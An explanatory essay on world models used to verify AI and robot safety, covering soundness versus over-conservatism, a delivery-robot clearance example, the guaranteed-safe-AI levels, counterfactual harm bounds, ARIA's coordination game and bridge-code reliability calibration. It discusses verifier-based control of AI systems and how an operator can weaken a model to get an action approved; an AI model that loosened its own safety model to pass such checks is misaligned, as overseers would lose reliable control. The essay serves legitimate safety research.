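# Conservatism and usefulness in world models used to verify safety

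## What a safety-verifying world model is and the two ways it can fail

A safety-verifying world model is a mathematical description of what may happen after each action a machine could take. Engineers build it so that a procedure can check, before the machine acts, whether the action is safe enough. They have used such models for years where the surroundings are known or controllable, as with aircraft controllers. In the 2020s, some AI researchers proposed extending the method to far more general systems, including ones that design molecules or act among people.

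Verifying safety with a world model is attractive because testing copes badly with rare events. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calculates that road tests would need about thirty billion miles to support a claim of one death per billion hours of driving. Any change to the planning code restarts the count. A proof covers infinitely many situations at once, but only situations in the model. It can therefore pass a dangerous action if the model leaves out something that happens. But if the model includes everything anyone can imagine, it may be impossible to prove any action safe.

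### Model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general approach with three parts. The *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. The *verifier* checks whether an action, or a policy (a rule for choosing actions), meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI that proposes the actions can remain a black box. For a machine that synthesises DNA to order, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, the specification would forbid sequences useful for making pathogens, and the verifier would have to clear each order before synthesis.

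In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the system's observation and the next state. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, for example the probability that nothing unacceptable happens. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

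A safety proof applies only to the model. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to verify collision-avoidance rules, but they note that verification can show only that the model contains no bugs, not that it is realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this gap with a simple bound. If there is reason to think the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a proof of safety over n steps supports a belief of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will be safe in reality. Even with a flawless proof, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps when ε is 0.1%.

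A world model can predict accurately on average and still be unsafe to rely on for verification. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, describes a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner picks it. By then the robot may not have time to stop, even though the model could be right about nearly everything else on the route. Planning also makes the danger greater than one would expect from the model's average error, because a planner searching for the best-looking action can choose one whose outcome the model predicts too optimistically.

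### Sound models and useless ones

A model is *sound* if its allowed behaviours include everything the real system can do in the respects the specification mentions. For example, a model for avoiding collisions must include people's positions and speeds but can omit the colour of their coats.

Soundness has a more exact definition for models that describe the world coarsely. Such a model is a sound abstraction if, whenever the world moves from one state to another in one step, the model can also move in one step from its coarse description of the first state to its coarse description of the second.

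Most sound models are *over-approximations*, meaning that they allow all real behaviours and also some impossible ones. They usually do this through *nondeterminism*, which lists what may happen without assigning probabilities, so the verifier must check every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this especially for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of a person that is both accurate and readable, and point out that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Writing down the range of things a pedestrian might do is much easier. The *uncertainty set* is the collection of possible worlds, parameters or behaviours against which safety must hold, and its size largely determines how pessimistic the model is.

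A verifier can then go wrong about an action in two ways. *False acceptance* means passing an action that is in fact too dangerous. *False rejection* means refusing an action that is in fact safe enough. A sound model prevents false acceptance, provided the specification is right and the verifier never errs on the optimistic side. It does nothing to limit false rejection. Take a model in which anything at all may follow any action. Nothing real can fall outside it, so it is sound, and a verifier that relies on it has to refuse everything. Soundness alone is therefore easy to get. What is hard is soundness with an uncertainty set small enough to leave something to do. (Giving up soundness is no guarantee of usefulness, by the way. A model can list dangers that don't exist and leave out ones that do.)

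*Conservatism* is the degree to which a model or rule overstates danger relative to the best available estimate. Too much of it can make normal driving impossible, as a rule for following another car from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows. The rule sets the safe distance as the distance the rear car needs to react and stop, minus the front car's braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the front car's speed and a is the hardest braking the rule allows for. The true a is unknown, and assuming a larger value makes the model sounder because fewer real cars will brake harder than that. But as a goes to infinity, the front car's braking distance goes to zero, so the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. A guarantee against any accident at all would be even more restrictive. It "amounts to staying in the parking lot", because neighbouring cars on a highway can always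 swerve into you.

### A delivery robot and a person four metres away

A small example has all of this in it. A delivery robot moves along a pavement at 2 m/s. It needs up to 0.5 s to react and brakes at 4 m/s². The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person, which Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety. ("No contact ever" would be hopeless, because people can walk into a parked robot.)

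The robot covers 1 m while reacting and another 0.5 m while braking, so it stops in 1 s and 1.5 m. If people may move at up to u m/s, someone heading straight for it can cover u metres in that second, so the robot needs more than 1.5 + u metres of clearance. The clearance formula that Mitsch and colleagues proved by machine gives the same distance for a robot that holds its speed. These numbers are plausible, since the pavement robot simulated in *Safe Motion Planning for a Mobile Robot* (2022) had a top speed of 2 m/s and detected pedestrians within 4 m.

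| Fastest person in the model | Clearance needed at 2 m/s | Fastest speed that passes with a person 4 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walker) | 3 m | 2 m/s, the robot's top speed |
| 4 m/s (running child) | 5.5 m | about 1.2 m/s |
| 8 m/s (sprinter) | 9.5 m | none |

With a person 4 m away, the walker model passes the action. The sprinter model rejects every forward speed, because a sprinter covers 4 m within the reaction time. If the robot's sensor also reaches only 4 m, the robot could never set off, even down an empty street, because there might always be a sprinter just out of range. Mitsch and colleagues found the same problem. For a robot with 0.25 m of room in a doorway, a 0.1 s control cycle and obstacles moving at up to 2 m/s, their tables give a maximum safe speed of zero.

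Suppose the person is instead a child who runs at the robot at 4 m/s. The action still passes the check against the walker model, so the robot keeps going for its half second and then brakes as hard as it can. They collide about 0.68 s after the decision, with the robot still moving at roughly 1.3 m/s. The proof is valid, but the model it relies on does not include a running child.

The walker model isn't necessarily a careless choice, because a real standard relies on something very like it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) sets the distance between a hazard and the device that detects people approaching it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a manufacturer's guide, gives the core of the calculation as approach speed times the system's response time, plus allowances, with walking speed set at 1.6 m/s. The standard doesn't cover running, jumping or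 falling, or people under 14. Those exclusions seem reasonable in a factory staffed by adults, but they would be a bad fit outside a primary school. The standard lists them on its first page, so a buyer can compare them with the site.

A person can also fall outside the model in ways other than speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a robot steering through simulated crowds, with 100 scenarios at each density. It succeeded in about 95% of scenarios with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. It beat the best rival method, by 18 percentage points in the densest crowd, without taking long detours. As with the delivery robot, it remains vulnerable to pedestrians who turn more sharply than the assumed bound or come into sensor range too late. Several pedestrians can also block every escape route together when the robot could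 have avoided each one alone, and no bound on a single person's speed or turning accounts for this.

The middle row of the table shows an option between letting the robot move recklessly and stopping it entirely. A model that allows for running children still lets the robot move, but more slowly.

### From level 0 to level 5

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if built. The scale does not measure how many actions would be lost at each level, but one can infer much of this from what the verifier has to check.

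At level 0 there is no world model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data, and a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, not what the outputs lead to. It therefore never rejects an action because of its consequences, which preserves usefulness but provides no protection against harmful outcomes.

Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Suppose its training footage contains hardly anyone running at robots. The delivery robot will then be barred only from the few actions for which the simulator happens to predict a collision, so it loses little usefulness. But nobody can inspect the simulator to check whether it fails to account for running children.

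At level 2, machine learning produces a distribution over causal models, and developers test it by checking whether it assigns enough probability to particular human-written models, such as those in the scientific literature. An action now has to be safe under competing models of the world. If a tenth of the probability goes to models in which children often run near schools, the robot may have to slow down there, even though everybody walks in the most likely model.

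Level 3 adds a full audit by human experts, which rules out actions for a different reason. A learned model might correctly predict that a woman looking at her phone will keep walking straight, but an auditor would probably not vouch for that. The auditor can vouch that she will move no faster than 1.5 m/s in any direction, and a model with that assumption doesn't let the robot use the narrow gap beside her. Making the model readable to auditors restricts the robot mostly around people.

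Level 4 requires models that have been formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. Physics permits an 8 m/s sprint, so the model must include sprinters unless other evidence excludes them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics won't be enough by itself. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of motion. A model without those facts has to leave toxicity open, and a verifier would then reject every new drug. The computation is also immense, which pushes modellers towards coarser descriptions, and these usually allow more impossible behaviours. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees, including sound abstractions of physical laws, as research that could pay off, but notes that such models "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World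 Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) instead proposes learning such models from experience, with a measurable error for the abstraction. If that works, an operator could begin to see how many refusals result only from a coarse description. The proposal is still a research programme that builds on partial results.

Level 5 also does away with the world model, by requiring that the specification hold in all possible worlds. In some of those worlds the robot's brakes fail or the pavement collapses, so no movement can be verified as safe. Only facts that don't depend on the surroundings can be verified, such as whether two programs give the same output on every input. Dalrymple and colleagues expect designers to mix levels within one system, perhaps using level 5 for the sensors and a much weaker level for the social world.

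Strictly speaking, the level and the conservatism of a model are separate matters. The level concerns the grounds for trusting the model, and an audited model that contains only walkers is less conservative than a black-box simulator full of sprinters. They tend to rise together all the same, since each step up takes away some of the guesses that were keeping the uncertainty set small. (Whether any level can cope with open environments is a dispute of its own.)

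### Where the caution sits

A verifier can refuse an action even when the world model is not at fault. Suppose the delivery robot can now accelerate at 2 m/s², the walker model is unchanged, and the person is again 4 m away. The simplest check in Mitsch and colleagues assumes the robot will accelerate as hard as it can until its next decision. It would then need 4.25 m, so the verifier refuses the action, even though the robot was only going to hold its speed. A refined check in the same work uses the acceleration the robot has actually chosen, which lowers the requirement back to 3 m, and the action passes.

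To keep the proof's arithmetic simple, both checks also measure distance along two fixed axes, which in effect replaces a circle around the robot with a square. A person 4 m away on the diagonal counts as 2.8 m away, so even the refined check refuses.

This conservatism comes from the verifier's approximations, and it can also arise with probabilities. Suppose the true chance of harm under the model is 0.2% and the specification allows 1%, but the best bound the verifier can prove is 3%. The verifier rejects the action even though its true risk under the model is within the limit. Better mathematics or more computing time can remove this kind of conservatism without reducing safety relative to the model, so it is sensible to address it first.

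The choice of u determines how conservative the model is. Lowering u from 8 to 4 requires evidence about how fast people move on that particular street. If that evidence is bad, the proof will still look as convincing as it did with u at 8.

Measurements of pedestrians can't determine how much risk they should bear, so Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the specification's threshold. The threshold also has no effect unless the model contains probabilities. If the model lists a sprinting pedestrian as possible but gives no probability, raising the tolerated risk from one in a million to one in a thousand changes nothing. One way to connect the two, suggested by Mitsch and colleagues, is to take the speed bound from a measured distribution of speeds, for instance its two-standard-deviation interval, which turns the guarantee into a probability of safety.

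Mixing these up can do real harm. If an operator mistakenly blames the world model for the crude check stopping the robot at 4 m, they can get the action approved by lowering the assumed walking speed to just under 1.3 m/s. The robot then moves, but the verifier is still unnecessarily cautious, and the model no longer includes people who walk at 1.5 m/s.

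## Deciding how much safety and how much usefulness to require

The operator who lowered the assumed walking speed had no target to check the change against. With a written limit on harm and minimum for useful work, anyone could have seen that the change met the minimum by risking more harm than the limit allowed. Both numbers should be written down before anyone adjusts the model, because afterwards it is too easy to pick a limit that the existing model already satisfies.

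### Harm compared with what?

The simplest safety requirement is absolute: the probability that anyone comes to harm must stay below some number p. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of a research programme at ARIA (Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency), sets out a version that must hold for every plausible starting condition. The same thesis gives an example of a bound relative to doing nothing. Slightly simplified, it reads:

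P( for some person v: v comes to harm if the AI acts, and v does not if the AI does nothing ) < 10⁻⁴

The world model runs twice with the same unknowns (such as the same weather and other drivers), once with the AI in control and once with a controller that does nothing. A case counts against the AI if at least one person comes to harm in the first run but not in the second.

This formula needs a time period, because a risk of 10⁻⁴ per day is about 3.6% per year. The words "some person" also make the limit stricter when more people are exposed. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-billion risk, the chance that somebody gets hurt is about one in a thousand, ten times the 10⁻⁴ limit.

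*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why the baseline matters with a medical example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have, since half of the people it kills would have recovered on their own. An absolute limit treats the two treatments alike, but the relative limit allows only treatment 1, as most doctors would.

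The relative bound fails when doing nothing is dangerous. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalized for damage that the crash would have caused anyway. Suppose an AI driver crashes on half of such bends. Everyone it injures in the car would have suffered the same injury without it, so its score under the formula is zero.

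| Action | Harm if nothing is done | Harm if the AI acts | New harm | Absolute limit of 10⁻⁴ | Relative limit of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50% | 20% | 0 | fails | passes |
| Treatment 2 | 50% | 20% | 10% | fails | fails |
| Careless driver on a bend | 100% | 50% | 0 | fails | passes |

An absolute limit rules out careless driving, but when every option is dangerous, it also rules out the best one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) makes the related point that if good health is the standard, a successful operation counts as harming the patient even when no better outcome was possible. Refusing to choose doesn't help either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with whatever rough probabilities they have. So doing nothing needs its own estimate of harm, and so does stopping, which can be as dangerous as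 any other action.

One fix is to choose a better baseline. Richens and colleagues allow the baseline to be any default action or policy, such as a placebo in a drug trial or standard clinical practice in a negligence claim. For the car, it could be to follow the road as a competent driver would. According to the 2018 work on side effects, such a default is hard to define independently of the task, but that matters less for a verifier built for one application. In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple also points to rules based on regret, which compare an action with the best alternative instead of with inaction.

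The default should then stay fixed. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a tuberculosis example in which at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. An operator who compares each new version of a system only with the previous one could approve two such changes in a row and leave most people worse off than at the start. Under ARIA's formula the damage is smaller, but ten upgrades, each just under the 10⁻⁴ limit relative to the previous version, could add up to nearly 10⁻³ relative to the original.

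Sawant and Stensrud prefer to measure harm as a fall in average wellbeing, which always ranks options consistently and which a randomised trial can estimate. But under this measure, gains to some people cancel injuries to others. *What's the Harm?* (2022) objects that a change with zero average effect can still hurt a sizeable group. It concedes that no experiment can reveal exactly how large that group is, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

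Death rates of 50% without treatment and 20% with it are compatible with any amount of new harm from 0 to 20%. A verifier that must cover every possibility has to assume 20% new harm for both treatments, which makes the relative bound no easier to meet than the absolute one. The verifier can assign zero new harm to treatment 1 only if the world model includes the fact that the drug is inert when it fails to cure, and someone has to vouch for that fact.

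For most systems, it seems sensible to require that total harm be no higher than under current competent practice, and that new harm, to people who would otherwise have been fine, stay below a small fixed number. Treatment 1 meets both requirements. Treatment 2 fails the second, and the careless driver fails the first when compared with a competent driver.

### Splitting the harm budget

Whatever the limit, the proof can account for only part of it:

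P(harm) ≤ P(harm in worlds the model covers) + P(the real world is not covered)

The second term counts every uncovered world as harmful. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the exact version, P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A), where X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound. In its example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

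| Harm proved within the model | Chance the world is not covered | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 0.0011 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 0.001000001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0002 |

Tightening the proof by a factor of 100,000 lowers the total by only 9%, while reducing the doubt about coverage by a factor of ten lowers it by 82%. None of the three rows meets a limit of 10⁻⁴. Meeting it would require more than 99.99% confidence that the model covers the real world.

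Ord and colleagues discount the second term, but for a capable system it is prudent not to discount it at all. Suppose one encounter in a thousand involves a runner, whom the delivery robot's walker model leaves out, and one runner in a hundred heads for the robot. Discounting reduces the gap's contribution from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. But the one-in-a-hundred figure needs evidence of its own, and planning tends to magnify a model's errors.

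Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals faced the scrutiny that top journals do. A doubt of 10⁻³ is at the low end of that range, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. A formal proof checker can remove nearly all the calculation errors, but it does nothing about the other two kinds.

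In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) arrive at the same arithmetic in their work on software reliability. An expert who is 1 − x confident that a system's failure probability is below y must allow for a failure probability of x + y − xy. To claim a failure probability of 10⁻³, for example, the expert must be 99.91% confident that it is below 10⁻⁴.

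Experience without failures strengthens a safety claim a good deal. Someone 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 can at first claim nothing better than about 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, they can claim 0.00057, although under these assumptions the claim never gets below 0.0005. The calculation assumes that nobody misses a failure and that the demands are typical of real use, which fifty August mornings outside a closed school would not be. Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument for safety also reduces the doubt, to the extent that it is independent of the first.

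### Measuring usefulness

Three measures of usefulness are easy to compute from a log of situations and candidate actions:

- **Share of safe actions rejected.** Of the actions that are in fact safe enough, this is the fraction the verifier refuses. Someone has to establish which ones are safe by other means, such as detailed simulation or a slower and more exact check.
- **Share of situations with at least one permitted action.** Doing nothing must not count as an action here, or the answer may be 100% for a system that never moves.
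- **Share of unconstrained performance retained.** This is the verified system's gain over doing nothing, divided by the unconstrained system's gain over doing nothing.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 decisions, each with four candidate speeds (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s). In 80 of them nobody is within 10 m, and in the other 20 a person is 4 m away. Everyone is in fact walking, so all 400 candidates are safe.

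| Fastest person in the model | Safe actions rejected | Situations with a permitted move | Average speed retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Running child | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Sprinter | 20% | 80% | 80% |

If every route ends at a door with a receptionist standing 4 m away, the robot completes no deliveries under the sprinter model, even though that model looks tolerable here. Finished tasks are therefore the best measure of performance, while averages per decision help to find where the losses occur.

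Arbital's *Safe but useless*, a page from an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, describes the limiting case, the objection that a safety measure works only when enforced so strictly that the AI can no longer do anything worthwhile. Scissors wrapped in foam rubber, for example, are harmless but can't cut paper. The page gives a rock as the ideal model of a safe but useless agent. It also describes a superintelligence that may output only a single bit, confirming that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. With a proof checker between them and the machine, people could trust that bit even if they distrusted the machine, but the page reports no known way to save the world with it.

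A rock scores perfectly on ARIA's formula because acting and doing nothing are the same for it, but it retains 0% of performance. It would fail any absolute limit if it were put in control of a car on a winding road. The theorem machine might retain nearly all performance as a tool for mathematicians but almost none as a defence against catastrophe, so the requirement has to specify the task before anyone computes a percentage.

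### ARIA's 5% condition

Dalrymple's thesis says that safety doesn't matter unless the system performs well enough to be an "acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". It proposes that rival developers could agree to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems if this yielded more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value to the world economy and the restriction could end within 15 years. By then, verified systems would have made the world robust enough to lift the restriction.

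The figures are for a two-player game in the thesis's Appendix B. Each player chooses safe or mainstream development. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and safe AI has a 0.6% chance. If only one player chooses safe, that player has a 5% chance of winning. Losing to a mainstream winner whose AI turns out well is worth 0.1, while losing to a safe winner is worth almost as much as winning, because safe developers are assumed to share.

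The value of safe development, α, depends on how long the restriction lasts. If it lasts T years and yields a fraction α₀ of the unconstrained value in each of them, then

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ = 1/1.0533 discounts each later year. For T = 10 and α₀ = 16.9%, α comes to 0.66. Most of that is value from after the restriction ends. The payoffs to a player are then:

| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
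|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player who defects from an agreement gets 0.51, which comes from a 95% chance of winning, halved by the risk of an accident, plus a little from the races that the safe rival wins. Mutual safety gives each player 0.66, so neither gains by defecting alone, and mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a player whose rival races gets 0.28 by racing and 0.08 by holding back. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a player should choose safety only if at least 57% sure that the rival will too.

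Changing the 5% in the formula has little effect on the result. Mutual safety is an equilibrium whenever α is above about 0.505. If the restriction lasts 13 years or less, α stays above that threshold even if verified systems yield nothing in the meantime. If they yield 5%, the restriction can last about 14 years, and a full 15 years would require nearly 9%. In a later revision, Dalrymple puts the values perceived at the time at 30 years and 3%, at which both players prefer racing, and hopes to move them to 13 years and 6%. Nearly all of the improvement would come from the shorter restriction.

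The accident probability matters more. The thesis sets it at 50% on the ground that this is the least confident assumption, so it isn't an estimate from evidence. In the ten-year case, players who put the risk below about 34% would do better by defecting. (Agreement has also become a more distant prospect: Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis, considers a timely international consensus less likely than before.)

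The 5% figure is therefore a poor target for a single product. Players in the game accept a severe loss because they expect a large reward when the restriction ends. A firm running delivery robots can't expect such a reward, and if the verified robot does only 5% of the work, the firm will buy a different one. A product's minimum usefulness should be based on what its customers would otherwise use.

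### Who should choose the numbers

There is good reason not to let the operator of a delivery robot set the limit on harm, since the operator collects the revenue while pedestrians bear the risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is too much. In the meantime, they recommend that companies define their own risk thresholds and use them to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability beyond which a system counts as too dangerous. They recommend that companies base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are still unreliable.

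ARIA's formula treats all harmful events alike, whether a sprained ankle or a thousand deaths. A regulator could also fix this weakness by using the societal risk curve that Dalrymple and colleagues mention, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size.

Estimating the chance that the model fails to cover the real world is a factual question, so it requires expertise more than legitimacy. But the people who built the model have reasons to underestimate that chance, so independent reviewers should have the last word. Operators and users are the best judges of how little useful work is acceptable, since they know when they would go back to the old system.

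Sometimes no available model meets both requirements. Bishop and colleagues recount how this happened with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The target for its emergency shutdown software was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence showed the software met it. Reviewers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would do, partly because the software had a simpler hardware backup for which they could justify a stronger reliability claim. The regulators then accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

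## Setting safety margins to meet a target failure probability

A target failure probability, such as the one failure in 1,000 demands that reviewers settled on for Sizewell B, has to be converted into a margin before an engineer can use it to decide how thick to make a beam or how much room to leave around a robot. Structural engineers have worked on this conversion since at least the 1960s. Their method shows how much a margin should grow when uncertainty grows, which a modeller needs to know when deciding how pessimistic to be.

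### Load, strength and the distance between them

The *load* S is whatever pushes a structure towards failure, such as the weight of trucks on a bridge. The *resistance* R is the largest load the structure can carry. Both are uncertain, and the structure fails if S exceeds R. For the delivery robot, the load would be the clearance it needs and the resistance would be the clearance it has.

If R and S are independent and normally distributed, their difference R − S is normal too. It has mean μR − μS and standard deviation √(σR² + σS²). The *reliability index* β counts how many of those standard deviations separate the mean difference from zero:

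β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017) uses these formulas for highway bridges and treats them as accurate enough in practice even when the distributions aren't normal.

Take a mean load of 100 and a strength whose standard deviation is 10% of its mean.

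| Load variation | Mean strength | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 183 | 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 15% | 231 | 4.75 | 1 in a million |
| 30% | 233 | 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 30% | 183 | 2.36 | 0.9% |

Making the structure about 230 times less likely to fail takes 26% more strength. If the load's variation doubles, the structure needs 27% more strength just to keep the original risk. An engineer who misses the change and leaves the strength at 183 ends up with a structure about forty times more likely to fail than intended. So the failure probability under a fixed safety factor, such as "1.83 times the average load", depends on how much the load varies.

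Extra strength can also stop helping. Because the strength's standard deviation here grows with its mean, β can never exceed 1 divided by the strength's variation. At 10% variation the ceiling is 10, which is no obstacle. At 30% it is 3.3, and no amount of material will get β to 3.5. (The exact ceiling is partly an artefact, since a normal curve allows negative strengths.)

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Target Reliability* recommends a lower reliability target where load or strength varies by more than 40%, as in many earthquakes, because meeting a high one would cost too much. That may make economic sense for buildings, but copying the rule for an AI system would mean accepting the most risk where people know least.

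### How code writers choose the factors

Designers of ordinary bridges don't need to calculate β. They multiply each load by a *partial factor*, usually above 1, multiply the strength by another factor of at most 1, and check that the reduced strength still exceeds the enlarged load. The people who write the design code choose the factors in advance, by a procedure called calibration:

1. Collect data on loads and strengths, and find the mean and spread of each relative to the nominal value that designers will use.
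2. Calculate β for a wide range of existing designs.
3. Choose a target β, with the designs that have served well as a guide.
4. Fit factors that bring new designs as close to the target as possible, whatever their span or material.

The factors are easy to fit in the example above. If the structure with mean strength 183 fails, load and strength are most likely to meet at about 133. Engineers call this the *design point*. It is a third above the mean load and 27% below the mean strength, so the factors on the two means are 1.33 and 0.73.

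American engineers began this work in the 1980s for the bridge specifications of AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. NCHRP Report 368 (1999), from a national highway research programme, documents the calibration, which had a target β of 3.5. ASPIRE (2008), a magazine about concrete bridges, equates this with about 2 failures in 10,000 for a single member such as a girder. The bridge as a whole is usually safer, because when one girder softens, its neighbours can take over some of its load.

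Nowak and Iatsko recount that the original calibration relied on a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks, because no other reliable traffic data existed. The surveyors had mostly weighed trucks that looked heavily loaded, and the engineers had to extrapolate from these to the heaviest load in 75 years. Nowak and Iatsko repeated the analysis with 34 million vehicles recorded at 37 locations in 18 states. They found that bridges designed to the existing code still had a β of about 3.5, with little scatter.

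The load and resistance factors that Nowak and Iatsko calculated from the design point were 10% to 15% lower than the existing ones. A lower load factor reduces the strength a bridge needs, but a lower resistance factor raises it, so the reductions don't imply that American bridges are 10% to 15% too strong. For a steel girder, the existing code multiplies traffic load by 1.75 and strength by 1.00, while Nowak and Iatsko recommend 1.6 and 0.9. Since 1.6/0.9 is 1.78, the strength required to carry traffic hardly changes. They did find a weakness in short spans, where real traffic is heavier relative to the load that designers assume.

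The original calibration also covered only girder bridges, so its factors were not guaranteed to work for other types of structure. Extending it to bridges built from concrete segments took further research, which ASPIRE's *Calibration of Rating Factors for Segmental Bridges* describes.

### European targets and a large scatter

The European standard EN 1990 sets stricter targets where failure would have worse consequences. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024), the revised version sets β over fifty years at 3.3 for lower consequences, 3.8 for normal ones and 4.3 for higher ones. These correspond to failure probabilities of very roughly 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. National authorities may choose other values.

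The revision gives no target for its top class, where the loss of life would be extreme, and JRC recommends assessing the risks of such structures individually. Under the JCSS guidance, such an assessment may even conclude that nobody should build the structure. A highly capable AI system would presumably belong in this class, so its developers can't take a target failure probability from the building code.

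How a fifty-year target converts into a yearly one depends on what is uncertain. Wind brings a new risk each year, so fifty years carry nearly fifty times the risk of one. Weak ground under a foundation is there from the start, so most of the risk from it falls in the first year. JRC cites an analysis in which the yearly β that matches 3.8 over fifty years ranges from 3.9 to 4.5, depending on the share of risk that comes from changing loads. A mistake in a world model is more like weak ground than wind, though an AI may take years to reach the situation where the mistake matters.

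A code can meet its target on average and still be far from it in particular cases. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 design situations, covering nine combinations of material and failure mode. They used the standard factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.50 for all variable loads. The weighted average was 3.74, close to the target, but individual values ran from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000.

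The main problem is that a single factor has to cover wind, snow and the loads from a building's use. When Köhler and colleagues fitted separate factors, they got 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for loads from use, and the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. The common factor had required too much strength from structures that mostly carry their own weight and too little from those that carry a lot of snow. In the terms used for verifiers, the rule was producing both false rejections and false acceptances, and raising or lowering it for all structures would have reduced one only by increasing the other.

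The European committee nevertheless kept the old factors. In the presentation *EN 1990 Eurocode*, the committee's chair, Formichi (2025), quotes the reasons from a background report: doubts about the theoretical basis, possibly far-reaching economic consequences, and "no urgent need from an unsatisfactory track record". The last reason is strong for buildings. Köhler and colleagues acknowledge that twenty years of use had brought no reports of higher failure rates.

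### Stacked pessimism

Margins can also accumulate without anyone choosing the total. Suppose a calculation adds five independent, normally distributed inputs with equal standard deviations, and an analyst sets each one at its 95th percentile. Each input is then 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so the sum is 5 × 1.645 = 8.2 of those standard deviations above its own mean. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 = 2.24 times that of one input, because high values of some inputs tend to offset low values of others. The sum is therefore 3.7 of its own standard deviations above its mean, and real cases exceed it only about once in 8,500, although the analyst may think of it as a 95% bound.

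Setting each input at about its 77th percentile gives a 95% bound on the total. The stacked version has a margin more than twice as large as intended, and with twenty inputs it would be four and a half times as large.

All this depends on independence. If rain lengthens the robot's braking distance, blurs its camera and makes pedestrians hurry, the inputs go bad together. In the extreme case where a single cause drives all five, the total exceeds the stacked value one time in twenty, just as the analyst wanted. So before removing any stacked pessimism, it's worth looking for common causes. (Limiting how many inputs the model allows to go wrong together is another remedy, and belongs with the choice of uncertainty set.)

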